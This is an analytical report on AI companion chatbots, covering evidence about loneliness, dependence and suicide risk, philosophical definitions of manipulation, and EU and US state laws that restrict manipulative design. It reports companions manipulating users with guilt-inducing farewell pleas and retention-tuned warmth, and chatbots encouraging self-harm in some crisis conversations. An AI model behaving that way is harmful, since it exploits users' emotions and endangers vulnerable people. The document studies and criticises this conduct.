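The trial also bears on the French result. Participants who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But they did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group did better than that group. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed opportunity more than direct harm. The comparison with the separate group was not randomised, so the French trial is stronger evidence on this point, but the two results are hard to reconcile.

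Other experiments on single features have mixed results. Fang and colleagues found no significant effects from the voice or type of conversation they assigned, and OpenAI notes that a more engaging voice did not leave people worse off. It also warns that emotional use is concentrated in a small group, which averages may miss. JCOTS describes an experiment with 3,000 people in which flattering, uncritical replies made later conversations with humans feel like more effort and left people less satisfied with their social lives. This experiment shows that a feature can harm users, although the harm was much milder than those that prompted legislation.

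Some of the features suspected of causing harm may also produce the benefits. De Freitas and colleagues compared an empathetic companion with an unempathetic assistant and a very basic chatbot, and concluded that feeling heard was the main reason loneliness fell. A provider that removed the warmth to prevent attachment might also remove much of the comfort.

### The benefits that users report

Users often describe much larger benefits than the trials have measured. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most of the young adults interviewed about their AI relationships thought the effect on them was positive. Some who were in treatment for mental health problems relied on a companion between therapy sessions, and one said it had helped them take their medication regularly. One of the 13 people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) called the relationship the most healing of their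 life. Five of the 13 valued being free of judgement, three said the relationship had helped them process trauma, and two said it had made them less lonely. Eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD and said this was a key reason the relationship suited them.

Users' accounts of benefit deserve the same scrutiny as reports of harm. People who are happy with a companion are more likely to keep using it and to agree to talk about it, while those who stopped are harder to find. Users also can't know how they would have felt without the companion. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* was unsure whether a companion had given the right answer or the one they wanted to hear. App reviews have the same weakness. De Freitas and colleagues found that 89% of Replika reviews mentioning loneliness were positive, but they caution that this does not establish cause.

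Programmes that measure loneliness before and after use also need a comparison group. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This is encouraging because a companion might be most useful to people like them, but a fall in loneliness alone does not show that the chatbot worked. The control group in the week-long experiment also improved by 10 points, without any companion. Even a real benefit may fade. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions in which symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three.

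The users may still be right. A trial's average effect could be zero while some people benefit a lot and others are harmed, and the people in these interviews may be among those who benefited. For the same reason, people who say a companion harmed them may also be right.

### What deaths and crises can show

Fraser and colleagues call the known deaths "sentinel events", meaning cases serious enough to reveal a danger before anyone can measure how common it is. A chat log can show exactly what a companion wrote to someone in crisis. If the companion encouraged a suicide or failed to direct the person to help, the product is capable of doing so, and its provider has a specific fault to fix.

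JCOTS describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had caused them severe psychological harm. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. The researchers selected these people because they reported harm, so the percentages can't be applied to ordinary users, but they show that the failures in the best-known cases were not unique.

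Individual cases can't show whether companions raise or lower the overall number of suicides. Fraser and colleagues point out that coroners and doctors rarely record whether someone had been talking to an AI, so the known deaths are probably an undercount. But nobody keeps a register of suicides that companions prevented either, and some researchers credit chatbots with reducing suicidal thoughts. The overall effect could be harmful or beneficial, and in either case a provider could be at fault for a particular death.

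### How a rare harm becomes numerous

OpenAI has published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT use involves suicidal thoughts or intent. Fraser and colleagues describe this as a share of interactions but multiply it by about 800 million users, which works only if it is a share of the people who use ChatGPT in a week. On that reading, the calculation is:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

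The total depends heavily on the unit. If 0.15% were a share of conversations, and the average user had ten a week, there would be 12 million such conversations.

Many of the 1.2 million presumably had suicidal thoughts before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have found the conversation helpful, so the figure is not a count of people ChatGPT has harmed. It shows how often the chatbot's reply could matter. If ChatGPT failed badly with one in 1,000 of these people, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would fail 1,200 people a week. A companion app with a million weekly users and the same 0.15% rate would have 1,500 suicidal users a week, so even a small provider should expect to encounter them.

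Under Learned Hand's formula, a provider with more users should also be willing to spend more on precautions. Suppose that a flaw contributes to one death a year for every 10 million users, and that a court would value each death at $10 million. A service with a million users would expect one death in ten years, which would justify spending up to $1 million a year on a fix. A service with 800 million users would expect 80 deaths a year, justifying up to $800 million a year. Fixing software for 800 times as many people rarely costs 800 times as much, so a large provider would find it harder to argue that a precaution was too expensive.

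### What a provider could foresee in December 2026

Foreseeability doesn't require proof of an average effect. A pool operator can foresee that a child might drown without knowing whether pools are good or bad for public health overall. The gap JCOTS identifies therefore doesn't excuse a provider from anticipating a specific danger.

By December 2026, any provider of a sizeable companion service should expect that some users will confide suicidal thoughts and that the model will answer some of them badly. JCOTS cites a study of adolescents' simulated or reported mental health emergencies. It found that general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots only 22%.

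 A provider that releases a companion without testing how it handles such messages could hardly call a dangerous reply a surprise.

Dependence in a minority of users is foreseeable too. Kirk and colleagues produced signs of it with four weeks of short daily conversations, and Replika's own research had already shown that its heavy users were often people in difficulty. A provider can't predict everyone who will struggle, but it can watch for warning signs such as a sharp rise in use. Providers have less evidence about children, since the British and French trials enrolled only adults and JCOTS describes the scientific evidence on minors as limited.

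Ordinary loneliness is a harder case. Before the French trial, a provider could point to experiments showing relief or no effect and reasonably believe that its companion was harmless to most adults. The trial gives a provider reason to suspect that daily personal conversations leave some people slightly lonelier, but it does not show which feature is responsible or whether that provider's own users are affected.

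## What makes influence inside a relationship manipulative?

A ban on manipulative design would not require proof that a companion had harmed anyone, which makes it attractive while the evidence of harm is so incomplete. But it would require a way to tell manipulation from other influence, which is difficult when users want the product to affect their feelings. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, which all cover con artists but differ on which companion behaviors count.

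Five cases show where the definitions diverge. The first three are replies to a user's goodbye, taken from the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

- The companion answers, "You're leaving already?"
- The companion answers, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"
- The companion says goodbye and tells the user to take care.
- A company tries several levels of warmth and releases the one that keeps the most subscribers. No single message is objectionable.
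- A user asks for a jealous partner and gets one.

### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) imagine a manager at a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work late. She is persuading them if she argues that summer shoppers stay out longer or offers overtime pay, and coercing them if she threatens their jobs. Either way, the staff know what she is doing and can say afterwards why they stayed.

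Manipulation, on this account, is deliberately hidden influence. It affects a person's decision without their awareness, or by undermining the assumptions people normally use to work out what is influencing them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three scholars, adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

Two of their examples involve someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they are tempting her but not manipulating her, because she can see what they are doing. If they secretly plan to leave articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, they are manipulating her, even though she ends up making the better choice.

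It follows that an open guilt trip is not manipulation. Someone who knows that another person is trying to make them feel guilty, and gives in anyway, either can't resist, which makes it coercion, or is acting on a bad reason. "I exist solely for you" is a very open guilt trip, but it also falsely claims that the companion needs the user. Susser and colleagues regard deception as a form of manipulation, so the plea manipulates only users who believe it.

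"You're leaving already?" is harder to classify. The user can see that the reply invites them to stay, but may mistake it for politeness when a company chose it because it delays people. Uber used a similar tactic on drivers near the end of a shift, telling them, for example, that they were $10 short of earning $330. Susser and colleagues judge such messages by whether people can reliably guess why they are there. Smokers understand why a cigarette packet carries a graphic warning, but they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put it there.

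Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would disappear whenever its target noticed it. Governments could then fight it by teaching the public to be more alert, and leave the manipulators alone. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by also defining manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could object to such a practice even if some users saw through it. But the practice would still have to be hidden, and much of what people call manipulation isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples, which are hard to miss.

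### Misplaced feelings

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting levers inside another person. The levers control belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

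In one example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve. He is manipulating her even though he has told no lie and she already knows what he wants.

Noggle's standard is the manipulator's own idea of how the other person should think and feel. He chose it partly because it makes manipulation, like lying, depend on what the person believes. Someone who says something false is not lying if they believe it, and a child who sulks is not manipulating anyone if he really thinks his wishes matter most. The standard also allows honest appeals to emotion. Describing starving children vividly is not manipulative if the speaker wants the listener to give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves.

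On this account, a company that writes "I exist solely for you" into its companion's instructions acts manipulatively even if the user sees through the line. The line encourages guilt about leaving, which makes sense only if somebody suffers when the user goes, and presumably nobody at the company thinks so. The reply "You're leaving already?" is a small manipulation if the company thinks the user ought to go to bed, but not if it sincerely thinks another ten minutes would do the user good.

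On Noggle's account, a company that truly believed lonely people ought to love its product could play on their emotions to bring that about without manipulating them. Noggle accepts such results but says sincere people can still deserve criticism on other grounds. The philosopher Anne Barnhill has a similar theory, but hers also considers whether the influence typically goes against the target's interests, so sincerity alone would not clear the company of manipulation.

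Noggle also doubts that manipulation is a good candidate for punishment, because outsiders can seldom know what the manipulator believed. It is easier to find out what a company believed than what a sulking partner believed, because the company has design documents and test results.

### Careless influence

According to Klenk, someone acts manipulatively if they try to get a person to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons for it to that person. They don't have to hide anything or intend to mislead. In an example Klenk borrows from Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels the trip.

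The account suits digital products because it focuses on why a company chose a feature. Klenk applies it to reminders from the meditation app Headspace. The reminders are manipulative if the designers added them to raise engagement for commercial reasons, but not if the designers would have dropped reminders that failed to show users a reason to meditate.

This definition is broad. Suppose a company finds that a gracious goodbye brings more people back the next day than a clingy one, and adopts it for that reason alone. The gracious goodbye would then count as manipulative, even if its wording were unchanged. Klenk acknowledges that a great many economic interactions would count too, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong, since parents often manipulate small children. That position is consistent, but a legislature that adopted this definition would need a second test to decide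 which manipulation to ban.

### Where the verdicts differ

Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will otherwise be upset. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. "Please don't leave, I need you!" applies much the same kind of pressure. Most of these philosophers consider such pressure only one form of manipulation.

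The table applies all four ideas to the five cases.

| Case | Hidden influence | Misplaced feelings | Careless influence | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're leaving already?" | Only if users can't guess why the reply is there | Only if the company thinks the user should go | Yes, if the company chose it to keep people talking | Slight |
| "I exist solely for you" | Only if the user believes it | Yes, if the company wrote it | Yes, if the company chose it to keep people talking | Yes |
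| Plain goodbye | No | No | Only if the company chose it purely to bring people back | No |
| Warmth tuned for retention | Probably, if the company conceals the tuning | Only if the company thinks users become too attached | Yes | No |
| Jealous partner on request | No | Probably not | Possibly, as with any fiction that moves people | Yes, but the user asked for it |

The accounts differ most on a companion whose warmth is tuned to retain users. None of its messages need be false or pushy, so the case against it depends entirely on how the company chose them. The jealous partner's messages look terrible, but the user wanted them. A regulator who read only transcripts would probably flag the jealous partner and miss the tuned warmth.

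Newer work has not settled the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 theory by Massimo Renzo, in which manipulators exploit people's ability to reason by interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. This fits a companion that says "I need you" well, because a decent person does have reason to comfort someone in distress, and the companion simulates the distress. But theories of this kind still need an account of which reasons count, since a user's moral reasons and self-interested reasons may conflict. Cass Sunstein, also writing in 2025, proposes a right against manipulation and applies it to AI.

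### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

The accounts of manipulation given by Susser and colleagues, Noggle and Klenk all depend on somebody's aim. A language model that learned to plead from novels, or from training that rewarded long conversations, may not have one. On a strict reading of Noggle's account, its pleading is not manipulation, because nobody tried to make the user feel something while believing that feeling was misplaced. Klenk raises the opposite possibility, that machines may be unable to aim at revealing reasons, which would make it hard for them to influence people without manipulating them. Neither result helps someone decide whether a particular message was acceptable.

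*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four dimensions of manipulation without settling on a single definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition of intent is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, and makes no claim about consciousness. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm means they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

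Incentives, intent, covertness and harm are all hard to use as tests for manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never act on it, or may manipulate them without one because it is imitating its training data. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Users don't know many things about a chatbot, such as how the company trained it, and it is unclear which of these gaps in their knowledge make its influence covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) considers covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Judging harm requires a view about which changes in a person are bad.

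The dimensions are still useful for describing the five cases. Tuned warmth has a strong incentive behind it and is very covert, but its harm is uncertain. "I exist solely for you" may have the same incentive behind it with very little covertness. The same may be true of "You're leaving already?", though less is at stake. A plain goodbye is usually low on every dimension. A companion that plays a jealous partner at the user's request isn't covert, but how much harm it does depends on the user.

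Intent may also be easier to test than it sounds. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal to identify agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. Engineers could apply this to a companion by retraining it in a setting where pleading no longer prolongs conversations. If the pleading faded, the companion had probably been doing it because it worked. Imitation would better explain pleading that continued.

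A legal system could also attribute an intention to the chatbot. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking to the intentions of the designer or the user, the purpose of the product, or the foreseeable effects of the system. Negligence law also tests for foreseeable effects, so a company could not excuse a companion's pleas by showing that no employee wrote them. A law against manipulation need not require intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

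### Why a relationship is harder than a shop

Someone on a shopping website usually wants to buy something and leave, so a site that hides the button for declining insurance obstructs what they came to do. Someone who opens a companion app may want comfort, flirtation or a good argument, and the app can't provide these without affecting their feelings.

Friends affect each other's feelings all the time, usually without objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even dressing up for a date is an attempt to influence someone by something other than reasons. One difference, according to Chen and Hiniker, is that human partners meet each other's needs out of mutual interest, while a company profits when the user invests in the relationship. A friend who says "don't go yet" is also giving up some of their own evening. Chen and Hiniker also cite research on how platforms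 exploit the effort people put into keeping up with friends and family. Users often experience that effort as ordinary upkeep of the relationship, so there is no separate moment of deception for a rule to target.

Noggle argues that genuine friendship depends on an implicit agreement not to manipulate. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, forthcoming in 2027) notes that Replika has invited people to create "an AI friend that really cares". A company that asks for the trust people give a friend arguably owes its users more candour than a shop owes its customers, because it has encouraged them to lower their guard.

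Simulated empathy shows how hard the line is to draw. A chatbot simulates empathy when it seems to understand and respond to someone's feelings without having any of its own. This can comfort people, and nobody has to design it, because a model that predicts a fitting reply to a sad message will often produce a kind one. Training on user feedback can strengthen the effect, since users tend to reward reassurance. Teo and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to hold the developer solely responsible. They also suggest that companions may not need sighs or invented life stories to connect with people. If so, a company could remove those features and still have the chatbot reply kindly.

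A companion can't behave neutrally. It has to answer a goodbye somehow, and even a curt reply affects people. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, make the same point about cafeterias, where some food has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to push a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a company can't avoid influencing its users, but it is still responsible for choosing a reply because that reply keeps them talking.

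Effects are also hard to judge because there is no neutral baseline. Carroll and colleagues ask what it would mean to remove a social media recommendation system, since users might then see random posts, switch to a competitor or use no platform at all. Similarly, the alternative to an hour with a warm AI companion could be an hour with a colder one, with a friend or alone. Whether the hour looks harmful or helpful may depend on which alternative it is compared with.

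Influence can also build up over months without any single bad message. A recommender system can't addict someone in one step, as Carroll and colleagues note, but a capable system optimising over many steps could try to. A company that trains only for short-term measures may still drift toward such a system if it retrains repeatedly and always keeps the most profitable version. *Manipulation and the AI Act* compares this cumulative harm to losing years to mindless scrolling.

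### Consent to a fiction

Many users know that their companion isn't a person and choose to pretend it is. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, compare talking to a chatbot with reading a novel or playing a video game. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that people engage with fiction much as children play make-believe. A user can be attached to a companion without being deluded about what it is, just as someone watching a horror film about snakes can feel afraid without believing they are in danger.

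One of their examples is Ayrin, a 28-year-old who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and asked for him to be "dominant, possessive, and protective". She says she doesn't believe he is real, but that his effects on her life are. A request like hers makes possessive messages much less troubling than if a company sent them uninvited. Carroll and colleagues likewise consider influence to be persuasion when people know about it and meaningfully assent to it.

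But not everyone regards the relationship as fiction. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) examined the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendisAI, surveyed 43 people from AI companion communities and interviewed 13. People's views about their companions' agency varied, and community members preferred not to be called "users" because they felt the word diminished their experience. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) quotes a Reddit user who said, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her".

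A companion also differs from a novel because it develops the story in response to the user. Leo added two other lovers to the story, building on a fantasy that Ayrin had shared. Someone who asks for a possessive boyfriend has not agreed to every turn the story might take.

It seems reasonable to separate what happens inside the story from the user's decisions outside it. A person who asks for jealousy has agreed to jealous scenes, but not obviously to jealous notifications during dinner with a friend or a quarrel that ends only when they pay for more messages. Users often leave the story by saying goodbye, so a plea to stay at that point needs clearer permission than one in the middle of a scene. Voinea and colleagues hold companies morally responsible for foreseeable harm partly because the companies design chatbots to blur the boundary between fiction and reality. Character.AI tells users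 that everything its characters say is made up, but a one-line disclaimer may have little effect when the product is designed to feel real.

### Weaknesses that the relationship creates

A manipulator usually exploits a weakness that already exists. Susser and colleagues, for example, discuss a leaked Facebook document. An Australian newspaper reported that the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt worthless, but Facebook said the report was misleading. An AI companion can also create the weakness. Teo and colleagues use the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that develop through continuing interaction and that nobody can fully specify beforehand.

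Suppose a healthy, sociable man of 40 starts using a companion to practise Spanish. He probably wouldn't count as vulnerable. A year later he has told it things that nobody else knows, and he talks to it whenever he can't sleep. If the companion had said "Please don't leave, I need you!" in the first week, he would have laughed, but now the same plea might keep him awake.

Anyone who loves someone is open to being hurt by them, so this vulnerability is not wrong in itself. The concern is how the company uses it. Rules that protect fixed groups, such as children, would not cover him, and a test that ends with a goodbye after four messages would not detect his vulnerability. The idea is plausible but still seems untested.

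### Incentives, endorsement and interests

A regulator might avoid the philosophical dispute by looking at what the provider stands to gain. This test would catch warmth that had been tuned for profit, which transcripts don't reveal, and it would not require anyone to establish what the company's staff believed. It also suggests a remedy, which is to change what companies reward in training. Carroll and colleagues expect a significant share of learned manipulation to come from training incentives, so this could prevent much of it. But almost anything that makes a companion pleasant also helps to keep subscribers, so a test based only on incentives would count good jokes as manipulative, as well as guilt trips. It would also miss manipulation that earns the provider nothing, such as pleading by a charity's free companion that had learned to do so from romance novels.

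Another test is whether users would accept the influence if someone explained it to them. A company might have to say, "Your companion claims to need you because people who read that stay about 26 seconds longer", the difference De Freitas and colleagues measured. Most users would presumably object. Few would mind learning that a companion says goodbye politely because people like it, and someone who requested a jealous partner has already approved the jealousy.

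Knox and colleagues similarly distinguish what people want now from what they want on reflection. Giving a cigarette to someone who craves one but is trying to quit satisfies only the immediate desire. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would want to spend on a platform next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

The relationship can shape the user's answer. A user who has come to depend on a companion may endorse everything it does, including whatever made them dependent. Asking at the start avoids this, but it holds people to what they wanted before they knew what the relationship would be like. Children may not understand the explanation. A provider that runs the survey also has an interest in the result. Explaining harmless charm can spoil it. Even so, this approach gives sensible answers about the three replies to a goodbye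 and the jealous partner more easily than any of the philosophers' definitions does.

A regulator could look at whether users end up worse off, which requires no theory of machine intentions. This test could catch gradual dependence even if each message was harmless on its own. But it misses manipulation that does little harm or even does good. For example, a companion that lied to keep a suicidal user talking until help arrived might be manipulating them and be right to do so. The test also requires someone to decide whether an evening with a companion is worse than an evening of television, and reasonable people will disagree.

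"I exist solely for you" looks manipulative when judged by the company's incentives and by whether users would endorse it, even if an extra 26 seconds of chat does no measurable harm. Tuned warmth is harder to judge. The company has an obvious incentive to use it, but many users might accept the tuning if they knew about it, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues detected no average harm from warmth. Telling users about the tuning would address the objection that it is hidden, but would not protect the minority who become dependent anyway.

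## How do laws word a ban on manipulative companion design?

The European Union, China and a growing number of US states now restrict manipulative companion design, but the EU's AI Act, China's national rules and New York's newest chatbot statute do not define manipulation. Instead, legislators have mostly added a further condition, such as serious harm, or named the specific messages or features they object to.

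To see how much a law's wording matters, suppose a companion replies "I exist solely for you, please don't leave" when two different users say goodbye. One is 15, and the other is a 40-year-old who started using a companion to practise Spanish and now talks to it whenever he can't sleep.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of AI practices. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and requires a regulator to establish a prohibited technique, a distortion of someone's behaviour, and significant harm.

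The technique must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". A written plea is not subliminal, because people can consciously perceive it. "Purposefully" looks like a requirement of intent, which would be hard to apply to a chatbot that learned to plead from novels. But the European Commission issued guidelines on the article in February 2025, and a report by the French law clinic SciencesPo DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, takes "purposefully" to refer to the product's intended use rather than the developer's state of mind. On this reading, the company also has to install safeguards that stop the product from drifting into manipulation. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could still read the word more strictly.

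The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. Under point (a), this means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. A regulator who can measure the effect therefore doesn't need to find a motive. Evidence such as the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues might help, but most of the people who kept writing also repeated that they were leaving, which makes it hard to argue that the tactics had impaired their judgement.

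The biggest obstacle to applying the ban is that the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission's 2021 draft mentioned psychological harm and the final text does not, but the guidelines confirm that psychological, physical, financial and economic harm can all count. They also give examples of companions that meet this requirement and companions that don't. As SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC interpret these examples, a companion is likely to cause significant harm if it also creates dependence and addiction, which can end in self-harm. Both organisations object that the requirement permits manipulation up to a threshold. That is true, but without some threshold the article might ban much of ordinary advertising. Harm is also hard to prove in practice, because dependence builds up over months and a regulator would need evidence about long-term users,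 which few people outside the companies have.

Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, instead of manipulative techniques, but it keeps the elements of distortion and significant harm. A 15-year-old qualifies by age. According to the report's reading of the guidelines, loneliness and grief do not qualify, although lonely and grieving people are among the most likely to seek out a companion.

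### European consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, the test is whether a practice is likely to change a consumer's commercial decisions, and significant harm is not required. A practice is usually judged by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, chooses rationally and knows that a chatbot doesn't need anybody. If it targets an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, it is judged by its likely effect on the average member of that group.

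SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC think the directive works much better against advertising than against the design of the product itself. For example, Character.AI used to promote its product as "AI that feels alive", which they consider potentially deceptive. Commission guidance from 2021 describes dark patterns and treats vulnerability as something that can vary with a person's situation. That might help the sleepless 40-year-old, but the directive's own wording is older and narrower.

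The Commission proposed a replacement, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and has large exceptions. The new ban would apply to every business with an online interface. It also seems to cover what a companion app's language model writes, because the conversation is most of what the user sees and the ban covers operating an interface as well as designing it. A provider might still argue that a sentence written by a model is not part of an interface.

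The proposal combines this general ban with a blacklist of designs that are always unfair. A leaked draft listed ten, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The Commission could extend the blacklist without new legislation. It could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect much of the EU. The revised test of vulnerability would include any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Bereavement would probably qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough.

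Early reactions differ on how much the proposal would achieve. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds significant advances but calls for parts of the text to be clarified or improved. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal would add an off switch for addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The off switch illustrates this problem, since a person who has come to depend on a companion may be the least likely to use it.

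None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force.

### Which chatbots the US state laws cover

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both laws address sustained, humanlike relationships, but they treat general-purpose chatbots differently. New York excludes a system "primarily designed" and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance, while California excludes a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance.

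New York's exclusion depends on what the company intended to make, so the provider of a general-purpose chatbot could claim it even if many people regularly confided in the product. The law could therefore leave out general-purpose chatbots, where most AI companionship seems to take place. A provider of such a chatbot would struggle to claim California's exclusion, because a chatbot that some people use for companionship is not used only for work. California's SB 243 applies only to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but a modern assistant with a memory can plausibly do both.

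*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that most of the 12 laws on the books by September cover only bots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship across conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any bot that simulates human conversation. All of these states except Hawaii exempt business tools and other narrow uses.

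### Reasonable measures and foreseeable capability

Ten of the 12 laws place extra obligations on providers when the user is a minor. Providers must generally take "reasonable measures" to prevent emotional manipulation and dependence, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from asking adults for help. They must generally also take such measures to prevent designs that maximise engagement, such as points or rewards for continued use. Most of these obligations apply only if the provider knows or has reason to know the user's age.

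This kind of rule resembles the duty of care in negligence. A provider that tested its companion for clingy replies, trained them out and monitored the results has probably complied even if one gets through, while a provider that did no testing probably has not. Cases in between are uncertain because legislators have not specified how much testing is enough or how rare failures must be. California's newer law, SB 1119, also requires reasonable measures, and adds risk assessments and independent audits.

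Connecticut chose a stricter test. Tobey and colleagues explain that a provider may not offer a companion to minors at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The test depends on what the product could do, not on how hard the company tried to prevent it.

Almost any large language model can produce a manipulative sentence if a user pushes it hard enough, so the Connecticut test, read literally, might exclude minors from nearly every companion. A court could narrow the test to what the bot can do in realistic use with its safeguards on, but providers can't count on that. California considered a similar test in 2025. AB 1064 would have barred companions that were "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, including encouraging self-harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and promised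 to build on SB 243 instead. In his veto message, he warned that the bill might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors.

### New York's list of features

New York's second law, S9051B, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, after the Assembly passed it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is broader than the state's 2025 law and covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts research and customer-service tools only if they can't respond on other topics, so ChatGPT and its competitors aren't exempt.

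The law restricts twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. Two concern sexual content and the promotion of suicide, disordered eating or drug abuse. The other ten bear on manipulation in some way. A chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human or alive, or that it feels human emotions;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- present anything as its own opinion or as an emotional appeal;
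- flatter the user;
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct reply;
- use health or personal information that the user shared over 12 hours earlier or in a previous session;
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professionals and trusted adults;
- pursue engagement in ways that override its own safety guardrails;
- have any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general has identified it by regulation.

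These restrictions apply to every user in New York, including adults, until the provider has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor.

The version of the bill that the New York State Senate first printed in January 2026 would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". It would also have let injured people sue, with a presumption in some cases that the chatbot had contributed to the injury. The final law dropped both provisions and left enforcement to the attorney general. But it made one clause stricter by covering flattery of any kind, rather than only flattery that a chatbot put above the user's safety.

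The list is so broad that it produces some strange results. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. In the first, a child confides something difficult and the chatbot replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which could count as flattery. In the second, a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts, but the law may bar the chatbot from using what it knows to warn them. The allergy case looks like a plain drafting mistake, since the clause on memory has no exception for safety.

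Opponents made broader versions of the same complaint. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), a memo from New York's main business lobby on an earlier draft, argued that the bill would in effect ban minors from essential online tools, including educational ones. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, also thinks the vague wording raises free-speech problems. Members of both groups have money at stake, but the examples from the Future of Privacy Forum suggest that the concern about overreach is fair.

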